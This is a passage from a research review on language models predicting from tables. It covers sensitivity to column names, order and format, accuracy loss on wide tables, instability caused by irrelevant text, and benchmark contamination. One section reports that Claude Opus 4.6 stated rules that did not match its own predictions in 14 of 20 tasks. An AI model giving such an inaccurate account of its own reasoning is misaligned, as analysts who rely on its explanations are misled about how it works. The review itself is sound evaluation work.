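GPT-4o mini's weights are not public, so the researchers looked for a cause in Llama 3 8B. Its errors before any change were lower than GPT-4o mini's, at 0.79 with ten exponential examples and 0.68 with 20. It was also much steadier:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Column names | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Column order | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| Rounding | 6.4% | 5.5% |
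| JSON format | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Row order | 9.7% | 3.7% |

Reruns of Llama gave identical predictions, so none of these changes come from random variation between runs. Renaming the columns barely affected Llama, although it had the largest single effect on GPT-4o mini. The prompts may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o mini received its examples as a list, whereas Llama received each one as a user question followed by the correct answer from the assistant.

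Liu and colleagues added up the attention weights that connect the predicted number to each example:

$$\text{RowAttn}(k) = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \sum_{p \in P_k} a_{op}$$

Here $O$ is the set of tokens in the predicted number, $P_k$ is the set of tokens in example $k$, and $a_{op}$ is the attention weight from token $o$ to token $p$, averaged over the model's 32 attention heads (sets of weights computed in parallel). They did the same for the names and values of each column.

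All three attention patterns were U-shaped. Examples at the beginning and end of the list received more attention than those in the middle, and so did the names and values at the beginning and end of each example. If the order of the examples means nothing, every position should get equal weight on average. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of numbers could share one distribution, rejected equal attention in all three cases ($p < 0.001$).

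The U-shape appeared again in a run with 20 different examples and in another where the researchers shuffled the columns. After the shuffle, whichever columns landed at the edges of each example received more attention. These results make it unlikely that the uneven pattern arose because some examples are more informative than others or because some columns have larger weights.

This is a plausible reason for sensitivity to row and column order, but renaming columns doesn't move them, so a bias toward certain positions cannot by itself explain an 82% change in error. The evidence also comes from the model with the small effects, and it is unknown whether GPT-4o mini has the same pattern. Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence. Because of the causal mask, a large weight on the last example may partly reflect the earlier ones. Finally, the researchers only observed the U-shape,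 and the evidence would be much stronger if they had flattened the attention and found that the predictions became steadier.

An earlier paper, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024), tried something similar on a simpler task, testing GPT-J and an older Llama model on examples labelled "foo" and "bar". The part of the attention calculation that depends on position increased the weight on later examples. After that part was removed from the heads under study, attention still differed between the original and reversed lists. Position information within those heads is therefore one cause among several, which fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that fixing positions but not the mask does not make answers consistent.

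### How much weight the experiment can bear

The largest effects come from prompts with as many examples as columns. Many different sets of weights fit ten rows perfectly, so any method has to choose among them on some other basis, and a large error is understandable. The error still should not depend on the order of the rows. A conventional method can choose the set with the smallest squared weights, for example, and will make the same choice however the rows and columns are arranged. The sensitivity also persists with 500 examples, where renaming changed the error by 29% with normal inputs.

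The experiment shows that presentation alone can greatly change the average error of a general-purpose language model, but it does not reliably estimate how much the error will change for another model or table. Both models tested date from 2024 and were small for that time. The sensitivity tests used only a linear rule, and most of the figures come from a single simulated table.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which measures how much each example contributes to a model's performance, also tests how the order of examples affects text classification and linear regression. Across several random orders of the same examples, the standard deviation of the loss was about 11% of its mean, which the researchers call relatively minor. It was minor for their purpose of deciding whether their method could ignore order, but it is less reassuring for someone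 who needs a single prediction. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, the losses from two random orders will differ on average by about 12% of the mean loss, which is more than most of the figures for GPT-4o mini in the table of five changes. The two papers disagree mainly about how large an effect can be and still count as small.

*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) tested Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, and found that shuffling the columns in 32 tasks reduced its accuracy only slightly. The model's developers suspect that people who compile tables put related columns together, such as a stock's high and low price, and that shuffling breaks up these useful groupings. This explanation cannot apply to Liu and colleagues' results, because their random columns have no natural order to lose.

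Other work found larger effects, though not in numerical prediction. In *Order Matters* (2025), reordering the examples changed accuracy on text tasks about as much as replacing them with different examples. The models had 0.5 to 27 billion weights, apart from GPT-5-nano, the smallest of its family. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about a table in the prompt, excluding questions that depended on the table's order. A single random shuffle of the rows and columns lowered the score of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, from 0.47 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

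As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the Minnesota experiment, with numerical targets and the same five changes, on a newer general-purpose model. For one setting with 1,000 test rows, this would take only 7,000 short prompts, covering the original run, a rerun and five altered runs. Ma and colleagues had newer models predict numbers, and removing the column names lowered the models' median $R^2$ by 0.34 with five examples and 0.04 with 100. But those names were informative, so some loss was legitimate, and the researchers kept the rows and columns in a fixed order.

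In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) report the closest reordering test on current models, though they asked for classes instead of numbers. They gave seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, a description of the columns and one row to classify. Shuffling or reversing the columns changed the answer for 15% to 23% of rows. For the open models, sending the same prompt again changed only 2% to 9% of answers.

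In a further test, closer to data fitting, Zhang and colleagues put 16 labelled rows in the prompt, then either mixed the classes instead of grouping them or wrote the rows as lines of text. This changed 7% to 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers and 15% of Llama 3.3 70B's, far more than resending the same prompt did. 14% of GPT-6 Luna's answers also changed, but this is not clear evidence of the same problem, because the researchers ran the model at a setting that picks tokens partly at random, and nearly as many answers changed when they repeated the prompt.

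## Experiments on 2026 models: wide tables and changes hidden by averages

GPT-4o mini did no better with 500 examples than with 10 on Liu and colleagues' normally distributed data, where all ten columns affected the target. In an earlier test by Vacareanu and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus nearly matched linear regression, but only one of the table's three columns mattered. The tests used different models, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a language model may struggle when it has to combine many columns. In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this idea and four rival explanations on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

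### Four explanations that failed

The researchers began with 19 small classification tables, 17 real and two synthetic. They dropped four that the model appeared to have memorised and four on which no conventional method beat guessing. For each of the remaining 11, they put 80% of the rows and their classes in the prompt and asked the model for the classes of the other 20%. The column headings were numbers, so the model had only the values to use. It could not run code or use other tools.

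To compare tables of different difficulty, the researchers rescaled accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{acc}_{\text{maj}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{best}} - \text{acc}_{\text{maj}}}$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{maj}}$ is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, and $\text{acc}_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of the best of eight conventional methods on the original table. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the most common class, and a score of 1 matches the best conventional method. Claude averaged 0.42.

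To test whether the classes in these tables overlap too much, Garnelo and Czarnecki shifted all the rows of one class in a straight line, in five steps. At the start, the centres of two classes coincided, and by the end a simple cut separated them. The conventional methods all succeeded once the classes were fully apart. Claude improved only slightly and got about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

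Another possible cause was the file format. A CSV file lists a table row by row, so the values of any one column are scattered through the text, and a language model might be unable to read down a column. To test this, the researchers added the correct answer to every row as an extra column, so the model only had to find that column and copy it. Claude did this almost perfectly, even with about 60 other columns in the table.

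Rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to the score, which suggests that long decimals were not the problem, even though each takes several tokens. Finally, splitting the test rows into two or four separate prompts, so that the model had fewer to classify at once, left the score almost unchanged, at 0.41 in both cases.

These tests changed one factor at a time, so they make each factor unlikely to be the main cause, but any of them could still contribute. The batch test also did not cover the common case in which a user asks about a single row, since its smallest batches would have contained roughly 8 to 35 rows, given the sizes of the tables.

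### More columns, same information

Tables with many columns usually differ from narrow ones in other ways too, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of width. Garnelo and Czarnecki used *random projection* instead. If $x$ is a row with $k$ columns and $R$ is a table of random numbers with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then

$$z = xR$$

is a new row with $d$ columns, each a random mixture of the old ones. The living area and number of bedrooms of the Portland houses could become four columns, such as 0.3 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms and 0.9 × area + 0.1 × bedrooms. The four columns contain the same information as the original two. Linear regression makes the same predictions from either version, because for any weights $\beta$ on the old columns there are weights $\gamma$ on the new ones with $R\gamma = \beta$, and therefore $z\gamma = x\beta$.

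The researchers projected each of the 11 tables down to a single column, then increased the number of columns step by step to the original width. The wider versions preserved more of the original information, and all eight conventional methods held steady or improved. Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per column, or 0.27 between 2 columns and 32. With 16 or more columns, it did no better than guessing on most tables.

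They then ran a cleaner version with 20 artificial two-column tasks, expanding the tables to as many as 64 columns without changing the information in them. The conventional methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's accuracy dropped quickly.

This is good evidence that width itself hurts, but a wider table also makes the prompt longer. The copying test partly addresses the effect of prompt length, because Claude could still find one value per row in a wide table. Predicting from a projected table, though, requires combining many values per row, which may depend more on length. Removing example rows while adding columns would keep the prompt the same length and separate the two effects, although it would also give every method less to learn from.

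Randomly projected tables are also harder to analyze than most real tables. In a real table, one or two columns often contain most of the information needed to answer the question. Projection spreads that information over all the columns, so a short rule about a single column no longer works.

Ma and colleagues obtained much better results on tables with 4 to 30 columns, using models that included the closely related Claude Opus 4.5. With 100 example rows and the column names removed, the models still reached a median $R^2$ of about 0.82, so names cannot explain most of the difference between the two studies. Ma and colleagues also asked about one row at a time and kept the original columns unmixed, both of which could have helped. Their median combines narrow and wide tables, so results on the widest may have been worse. The projection result is a good reason to test a model on a table of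 20 meaningful columns, but it doesn't show that the model will fail.

Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which makes a tabular model called Nexus, and both researchers wrote the white paper describing it. Their paper recommends purpose-built tabular models over language models but did not test any tabular models. This is a reason to want an independent replication, which would be easy because the paper gives the prompt, the settings and the code for the artificial data.

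### Prediction by distance

A classifier's predictions can be drawn as a map when the data has only two columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points from each of the 20 artificial tasks, which included spirals, stripes and checkerboards. They asked it to classify every point on a 20-by-20 grid, repeated the request with the grid points in ten different orders, and took the majority answer for each point.

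Next, they compared the maps with those of 252 versions of conventional methods. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which here gives nearby examples more weight than distant ones. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of grid points. A simpler method, which copies the class of the nearest example, agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements were near the borders between classes. The open model Qwen3-235B also behaved most like distance-based methods.

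If a language model mostly predicts from similar cases, it should add little once someone has already found those cases. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Vote* with four open models on 19 tables. For each test row, they retrieved the eight most similar training rows and gave them to each model. They also took a vote among the same eight rows, with closer rows counting for more. The vote was right 85.5% of the time. The best language model, Gemma 3 27B, was right 85.3%, and the other three were 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points behind the vote.

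When the eight rows split evenly between two classes, three of the four language models beat the vote, by up to 3.6 points. But when the rows were divided and also unusually far from the test row, all four did worse than the vote. These results are consistent with prediction by distance but do not prove it, because the researchers had already used distance to choose the examples. The models were also fairly small and older than Claude Opus 4.6.

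The description stops working for wider tables. On the benchmark tables, the best of the 252 conventional methods agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. Claude's accuracy in the batch test was 64.3%, so the correct answers would have agreed with Claude about as often as the best method did. Garnelo and Czarnecki then replaced a share of each method's predictions with the most common class. They let the share vary with the number of columns and tuned it to match Claude, but agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points.

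Part of the 64.8% ceiling may be due to randomness, because Claude was running at a setting that picks tokens partly by chance. If it chose one class 65% of the time and the other 35% on every row, no fixed method could expect to agree with more than 65% of its answers. Taking the majority of ten runs reduced this problem for the two-column maps, but the benchmark predictions came from single runs. Sending each benchmark prompt a second time would have measured this randomness and shown how much room there was for a better match.

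Nearest-neighbour methods in the projection test kept their accuracy as the number of columns grew, so ordinary distance-based prediction does not explain Claude's decline on wide tables.

### Stated rules that do not match

A user who cannot inspect a model might ask it to explain its predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki checked how well this works on the same 20 patterns, with 160 labelled points and 40 test points for each. They asked Claude for its predictions, an explanation in words, and the rule as a line of code. They ran the code to draw the rule's boundary and compared it by eye with the true pattern.

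| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

Claude stated the wrong rule in 14 of the 20 tasks. In four of these, its predictions were still good. These four are the most informative, because Claude could hardly have made those predictions by applying the rule it stated. An analyst who accepted the explanation would have had a false account of a method that worked. In the other ten, the predictions were also poor, even though the tables had only two columns, so a narrow table does not guarantee good predictions.

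A stated rule is still useful if the model gives it as code. The analyst can run it on test rows with known outcomes and, if it does well, use it in place of the model. The rule will give the same answer every time.

### Irrelevant text and single answers

All the scores so far are averages, which can hide changes in individual answers, as they did when Liu and colleagues shuffled the columns. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) measured how often this happens when a prompt contains irrelevant text. The paper tested question answering, not tables, but its measures apply equally well to table rows.

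The irrelevant text consisted of made-up words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". The researchers created ten such texts of about 10,000 tokens each and put them in front of questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times without any irrelevant text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts.

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly on its own, and $s_{ij}$ the probability that it does so after text $j$. With $M$ texts, the average change for that question is

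$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

*Instability* is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

*Worst-tail degradation* (WTD) is the average drop among the questions that the text harmed most, here the worst 10%. Suppose a test has ten questions, and irrelevant text lowers the chance of a correct answer by 60 percentage points on one question, raises it by 60 on another and does not affect the other eight. Average accuracy does not change, but instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60.

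Both measures are above zero even when the text has no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average through luck alone. Picking out the worst 10% increases this error, because it selects the questions most affected by bad luck. To estimate the noise, 1,000 simulated experiments drew every answer at random from those the model had given without the extra text. Any instability in these must be noise, so their average instability, the noise floor, was subtracted from the measured value. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, measured instability was 9.5 points and the noise floor was 4.6, which left 4.9.

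The corrected results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, include the following, all in percentage points apart from the first column of figures:

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
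| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four tests, but its worst-tail degradation reached 12.2 points on GPQA. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case in the table, because its average did not change even though it became about 20 points less likely to answer correctly on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

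One of the questions was 22 / 2 + 9. Without the made-up words, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then worked through the sum in its explanation and corrected the answer to 20. With them, it chose 19 and wrote that 11 + 9 = 19.

The instability figure is, if anything, too low, because the formula averages the changes across the ten texts before dropping their signs. A question therefore counts as perfectly stable if five texts improve the result and the other five worsen it by the same amount. Someone auditing a table should compare each altered version with the original separately.

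The changes were essentially uncorrelated between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so a cheap model could not be used to find the cases that were fragile for other models. A model's own uncertainty was a better guide. Its results tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, although this did not predict whether they would get better or worse.

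A chat history of 20 unrelated questions and answers, a more realistic kind of irrelevant text, made GPT-5.4 even more unstable than the made-up words did. This matters to anyone who asks for one prediction after another in the same conversation. The researchers did not test chat histories with tables, but starting a new conversation for each row takes little effort.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

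The figures above are for models answering without a separate reasoning stage. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering sharply reduced instability and worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, arithmetic slips had almost disappeared, but the model still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

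Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. On a test of factual recall, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, presumably because reasoning helps less when the model has the fact wrong.

Extended reasoning may not help table prediction as much. When Ma and colleagues turned it on with five example rows, accuracy did not improve substantially. They did not measure whether the predictions became more stable, so stability is worth testing separately before paying for the extra tokens.

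### The same pattern in tables

Besides shuffling columns, Zhang, Ye and Zha rewrote each table row as a list, as sentences, as JSON or as a Markdown table. Each of these formats changed the predicted class for 12% to 21% of rows in every model they tested. With Qwen3.8-27B, the predicted class changed for 32% of rows under at least one of six rewrites of format or column order. The share was 36% for Llama 3.3 70B and 43% for GPT-6 Luna.

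Rerun noise inflates the figure for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version of the model that returns a probability for each class instead of writing text. This version gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a request, so rerun noise cannot explain why 40% of its classifications changed under at least one rewrite.

Despite all these changes, the overall macro-F1 score (which gives every class equal weight) moved by less than one point for some models and by no more than seven for any of them. It moved so little because most of the changes fall on borderline rows, where a tiny shift in probability is enough to reverse the answer. The model is right about half the time on such rows, so roughly as many answers improve as get worse.

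Changes of this kind may be tolerable for a company that wants to know how many of its customers will leave, because changes in opposite directions can offset each other in the total, but that doesn't help a person whose loan depends on one answer.

Average accuracy is not always stable either. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items to process in a single prompt and arranged items with different labels in set patterns. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangements. This task differs from predicting a new row, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models are stable on average.

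### Reading the 2025 and 2026 results together

The newer results don't contradict the Minnesota experiment, because the studies tested different things. Liu and colleagues found that switching to JSON changed GPT-4o mini's error by up to 24%. Garnelo and Czarnecki rejected format as an explanation for poor predictions, but their format test only checked whether the model could find a value in a CSV table. They didn't test whether predictions changed when the same table was rewritten in another format. A model can read a CSV file correctly and still give a different answer when the same data arrive as JSON, as Zhang, Ye and Zha's results suggest.

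The findings on rounding are compatible for another reason. Garnelo and Czarnecki measured only average accuracy, so individual predictions may have changed in their experiments too. In the Minnesota data, individual predictions changed even where rounding barely changed the average error.

The largest effects are harder to compare. Renaming columns changed GPT-4o mini's average error by as much as 82%, whereas irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the same scale, as a relative change in error rate, irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's errors by less than 2% on every test and Mistral Large 3's by 14% on MMLU-Pro. The newest models may well be steadier, but the tasks also differ, because renaming columns alters every example in the prompt, whereas adding made-up words before an exam question leaves the question intact.

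These figures don't show the limit of what language models can do now. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and Garnelo and Czarnecki allowed it only 60 seconds per request. Zhang, Ye and Zha tested a September 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off. No one appears to have published results of the column test for a later model, although the input tokens for all 1,500 prompts cost Garnelo and Czarnecki only about $177.

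## Tests on real tables: memorised data and informative column names

Most of the experiments so far used random numbers or meaningless headings, so a model had little besides the example rows to learn from. People who ask a language model for predictions usually have a real table, with headings like "glucose" or "monthly income". Results on real tables are harder to interpret. Many of the tables researchers use have been online for years, so the answers may be in the model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*. Column names also let a model predict from what it has learned elsewhere, even if it learns little from the rows.

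Memorised answers to a public table are useless to someone with a private table, so contamination makes published accuracy higher than what that person will get. But general knowledge about glucose still applies to the private table.

### Asking for the rows back

Suppliers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for contamination by questioning the model. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested for memorised public tables, which normally circulate as CSV files whose text a model may have learned word for word. In their *row-completion test*, the model receives several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and must produce the next one. In three related tests, it must continue from the top of the file, supply one highly distinctive value from a row, or produce only the first token of the next row. A model cannot deduce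 a measurement to many decimal places, so consistently exact answers are strong evidence of memorisation.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old. Both could continue the opening rows of all six tables that had been online before 2021. GPT-4 could also reproduce later rows from four of them (Titanic passengers, diabetes patients, wines and iris flowers). Neither model showed any sign of having memorised any of five newer or restricted tables, including a credit table from the company FICO that people have to register to download.

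Bordt and colleagues then measured how much memorisation inflates accuracy. They gave GPT-4 20 example rows and asked it to classify new ones, using four versions of each table. The *perturbed* version changed a few unimportant digits and defaced names and ID numbers. The *reworded* version also gave the columns new names with the same meaning, such as "Body mass index" for "BMI", and left the name of the dataset out of the instructions. The *statistical* version replaced the names with X1, X2 and so on, and put every numerical column on a common scale. GPT-4's accuracy on the older tables was:

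| Version | Titanic | Adult (incomes) | Diabetes | Wine | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 81% | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Perturbed | 82% | 81% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| Reworded | 80% | 79% | 73% | 87% | 95% |
| Statistical | 65% | 63% | 62% | 90% | 92% |
| Logistic regression, for comparison | 79% | 86% | 78% | 98% | 97% |

Accuracy on the older tables fell by an average of 6 percentage points between the original and reworded versions. On the newer tables, the same changes made no significant difference. For example, accuracy on an income table from the 2022 American Community Survey was 78%, 78% and 77%. This contrast is good evidence that memorisation had inflated the scores on the older tables. The average is a poor guide to any particular table, though, because the Titanic table accounts for half of the total drop.

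Time series show the effect more clearly, because the same task can be tested on dates before and after the training data ends. When GPT-4 predicted the next day's Nasdaq index from the previous 20 days, its average error was 0.07% for 2020, which was covered by its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% in 2022.

However, a model that fails a recitation test because it can't reproduce a row exactly may still have learned a great deal about the table. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the tests on six open models. None of the models completed any of 250 rows from Adult, a census table that has been public since 1996 and is among the most widely used in machine learning.

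### Multiple-choice questions

Recognising something is easier than reciting it, so Silvestri and colleagues turned the test into multiple choice. In a *completion* question, they hid about a fifth of the values in a real row and offered five ways to fill the gaps. In an *existence* question, the model saw five complete rows and had to pick the one that was really in the table. The researchers favoured rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess. They asked 200 questions of each kind about four versions of each table:

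| Version | What changes | What a high score could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | Exposure to the table, or good guessing |
| Resampled | Each column is redrawn separately, which breaks up the rows | Knowledge of which values are common |
| Swapped | Categories trade labels, and high numbers become low | Reasoning from how the columns relate |
| Obfuscated | Neutral codes replace names and categories | Patterns that do not depend on meaning |

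They counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing on the real version of a table. By this rule, they found contamination for four of eight public tables. All six models in their final list were contaminated for Adult and Titanic, five for a table of credit card customers, and four for Iris. They found no contamination for the other four public tables or for a synthetic one.

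This test catches cases that recitation misses, but the rule is lenient, because a model can beat random guessing without having been trained on the table. In Adult, a person whose family role is "husband" is almost certainly male. The drop on the obfuscated version doesn't prove memorisation either, because neutral codes prevent this kind of reasoning as well as recall. On Titanic, the models also beat guesses based on how common each value is, but general knowledge of how the columns relate could still explain that result. A better control would be a new table with similar columns. For Adult, one already exists in the 2022 income table used by Bordt and colleagues, which was built to resemble Adult.

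The multiple-choice test can also miss contamination. Silvestri and colleagues used it on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and found no contamination from the diabetes table, although Bordt and colleagues had found that a Llama 3 model of the same size could continue the table's opening rows. Both results could be right if the model had learned only the top of the file, which often appears in tutorials, because the multiple-choice questions favoured unusual rows from anywhere in the table. Even when the test detects contamination, it doesn't measure how much the contamination raises predictive accuracy.

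### Withholding a class

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for memorisation by removing every row of one class from the examples and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to classify those rows. In a table of tumours, the model might receive only benign examples and then have to classify malignant ones. A method that learns only from the examples can only answer "benign", so it must score zero, as all eight conventional methods did. But Claude classified the withheld rows almost perfectly for breast cancer and Iris, and got many right for wine and banknotes, even though the column headings were only numbers.

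The researchers treated this as direct evidence of memorisation and dropped all four tables from their main analysis, but their benchmark prompt may also explain the result. It includes the words "True means class 1 and False means class 0", so if every example belongs to class 1 and the test rows look completely different, class 0 is a sensible guess. The conventional methods scored zero partly because they cannot output a class that is missing from their training data. The prompt also specifies that labels start from zero, so a missing number can stand out in a table with three classes.

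This sort of guessing works best when the classes are far apart. They appear to be in at least two of the four tables, since logistic regression reached 97% on Iris and 98% on wine in the comparison by Bordt and colleagues. Memorisation is still plausible, because GPT-4 could recite both tables. But the probe needs a control, such as a freshly generated table with two widely separated classes. If Claude also named the missing class there, it would be guessing. The two synthetic tables in the benchmark can't serve as the control, because no gap separates their classes. If the probe did mistake guessing for memory, then Garnelo and Czarnecki removed some tables on which Claude can do well without memorisation, and its average score of 0.42 on the rest understates its ability.

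The test can also make the opposite error and miss a model that has memorised the table. Such a model may still follow the examples, use only the labels it has been shown, and so score zero.

### Tabula-8B re-examined

Contamination is easier to establish when the training data are public, as they are for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on about four million tables from the web. Its developers reported in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* that, with 1 to 32 example rows, it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than TabPFN and XGBoost, a popular tree-based method. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined the reasons for this performance on 165 of the 329 tables in the original evaluation.

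They began with a baseline that the five papers they surveyed on language models for tables had all left out, which is to predict the commonest class every time. The gain over it is

$$\text{lift} = \text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the commonest class}$$

On a table about strokes, Tabula-8B was right 94.9% of the time, which sounds excellent until one learns that 94.9% of the people in the test rows belonged to the same class. On a table of Uber trips it scored 84.5%, while the commonest class alone would have scored 93.2%. Over all 165 tables, Tabula-8B had no gain over the baseline on 65, or 39.4%. The results depended heavily on the type of task:

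| Task | Tables | Median lift (points) | Tables with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | +2.5 | 30 |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Numerical target cut into quarters | 46 | +32.6 | 5 |

The baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because Gorla and Puduppully took the most common class from the test answers, while Tabula-8B had only four example rows, too few to identify that class reliably. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the claim that Tabula-8B beats XGBoost when both have equally few rows, but it does show that high accuracy on many of these tables is not evidence of learning.

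Results on the third type of task look much better, but many of its tables are price histories whose other columns reveal the answer. In a Bitcoin table, the model has to pick which quarter of the range contains the closing price. The other columns include the *adjusted* closing price, which is usually almost identical. For 9 July 2023, the prompt gives an adjusted close of about 30,171 and a top quarter that starts at about 20,297, so the model only has to compare two numbers. Of the 20 tables on which Tabula-8B was most accurate, 11 are price tables like this one.

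#### Answers in the training data

Gorla and Puduppully next searched Tabula-8B's training data for the tables it did best on. They found evidence of contamination for eight of the top ten, and the contamination took several forms.

In the simplest case, the training data contained a full copy of the test table. This table records whether 753 American women were in paid work, and all 753 rows were in the training data with their answers. Tabula-8B's accuracy on it was 99.6%. For the five price tables among the top ten, the researchers found data for individual days, including the answers, in several training tables. For a table of Pokémon characters, they looked up the 98 that a comparison model had got wrong and found every one in the training data with its correct type.

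A subtler case is a table from Peloton, a maker of exercise bikes, where the task was to predict the day of the week of a workout from columns that included its date. Gorla and Puduppully found no Peloton records in the training data, so a normal check for duplicates would have passed the table. But when they searched for "2021-11-30" together with "Tuesday", they got 844 matches in unrelated tables, such as one of transit delays in Toronto. They call this *task leakage*. Unlike a copied answer, knowing that a date was a Tuesday would also help with a private workout log. Still, an accuracy of 99.4% on this task does not show whether the model can learn from example rows.

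Tabula-8B's developers had also checked for contamination and reached a more reassuring conclusion. By matching column names, they estimated that at most a third of the evaluation tables were in the training data, and the model's lead over XGBoost was larger on the tables their search did not flag. Both findings can be true. The developers compared averages over large groups of tables and expected their search to flag many tables by mistake, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. Matching names can also miss copies. In the table about women's work, a column called "kids618" in the test appears as "k618" in the training data. Gorla and Puduppully searched only for the tables with the highest scores, so their results don't show how common contamination is in the rest.

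#### The same model without the tables

To measure what the training on tables had added, Gorla and Puduppully trained the same starting model on 50,000 general instructions and answers with no tables among them. They call the result Alpaca, after the collection of instructions. On the 119 tables with two or more ordinary classes, the average results were:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy | Lift (points) |
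|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.7% | −9.4 |
| Alpaca | General instructions | 58.6% | +1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | Tables | 63.5% | +6.5 |

Alpaca thus recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without any training on tables, and Gorla and Puduppully conclude that following instructions explains most of the performance. The 92.2% figure is weak evidence for this, because the lifts in the table imply that always predicting the most common class would be right about 57% of the time, which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Alpaca recovered only a quarter of Tabula-8B's lift. A fairer conclusion is that neither model did much better than the baseline, and that training on tables added about 5 points. Some of those 5 points may come from contamination, since eight of the ten tables that contributed most to them showed signs of it.

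For numerical targets divided into quarters, the researchers trained Alpaca on another 10,000 examples in that answer format, drawn from 20 tables excluded from the comparison. On the remaining 26 tables, Alpaca's lift rose from 5.6 to 25.8 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. Tabula-8B led by 17.9 points on the financial tables, but the two models were level on the other 14, with lifts of 6.5 and 6.7. The researchers attribute Alpaca's improvement to familiarity with the format. However, the examples were table rows, so they also gave Alpaca a small amount of training on tables. The 20 tables included gold prices and the share price of the games company Roblox, and Alpaca may have learned from them to copy one price column into another.

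#### What the column-shuffling test adds

Tabula-8B's accuracy dropped slightly when its developers shuffled the columns. They ran the test with 0, 8, 16 and 32 example rows, and the margins of error for the original and shuffled tables overlapped every time. The small size of the drop may look like a sign that the model had learned how tables work.

This is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because a constant predictor would also pass, as would a model that recalls a label from a distinctive value in the row. The developers also compared only average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. The test would be more informative on tables known to be absent from the training data, where the model is clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

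### Taking the names away

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, measured how much names help a model that has no example rows. They asked four language models to classify one row at a time, first with the column names, class names and a description of the task, then with only codes such as "Feature 2" and "Class 0". Testing each model on six fairly recent tables gave 24 comparisons. Masking this information lowered accuracy in 22 of them, and the average drop across all 24 was 20 percentage points.

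| Table | Average drop over four models (points) | Could the models have memorised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | Possibly (2018) |
| Brain tumours | 39 | Possibly (2022) |
| Rice growing | 3 | No, released after the newest model |
| Student behaviour in exams | 28 | No, released after the newest model |
| Loan repayment | 20 | No, synthetic records from 2025 |
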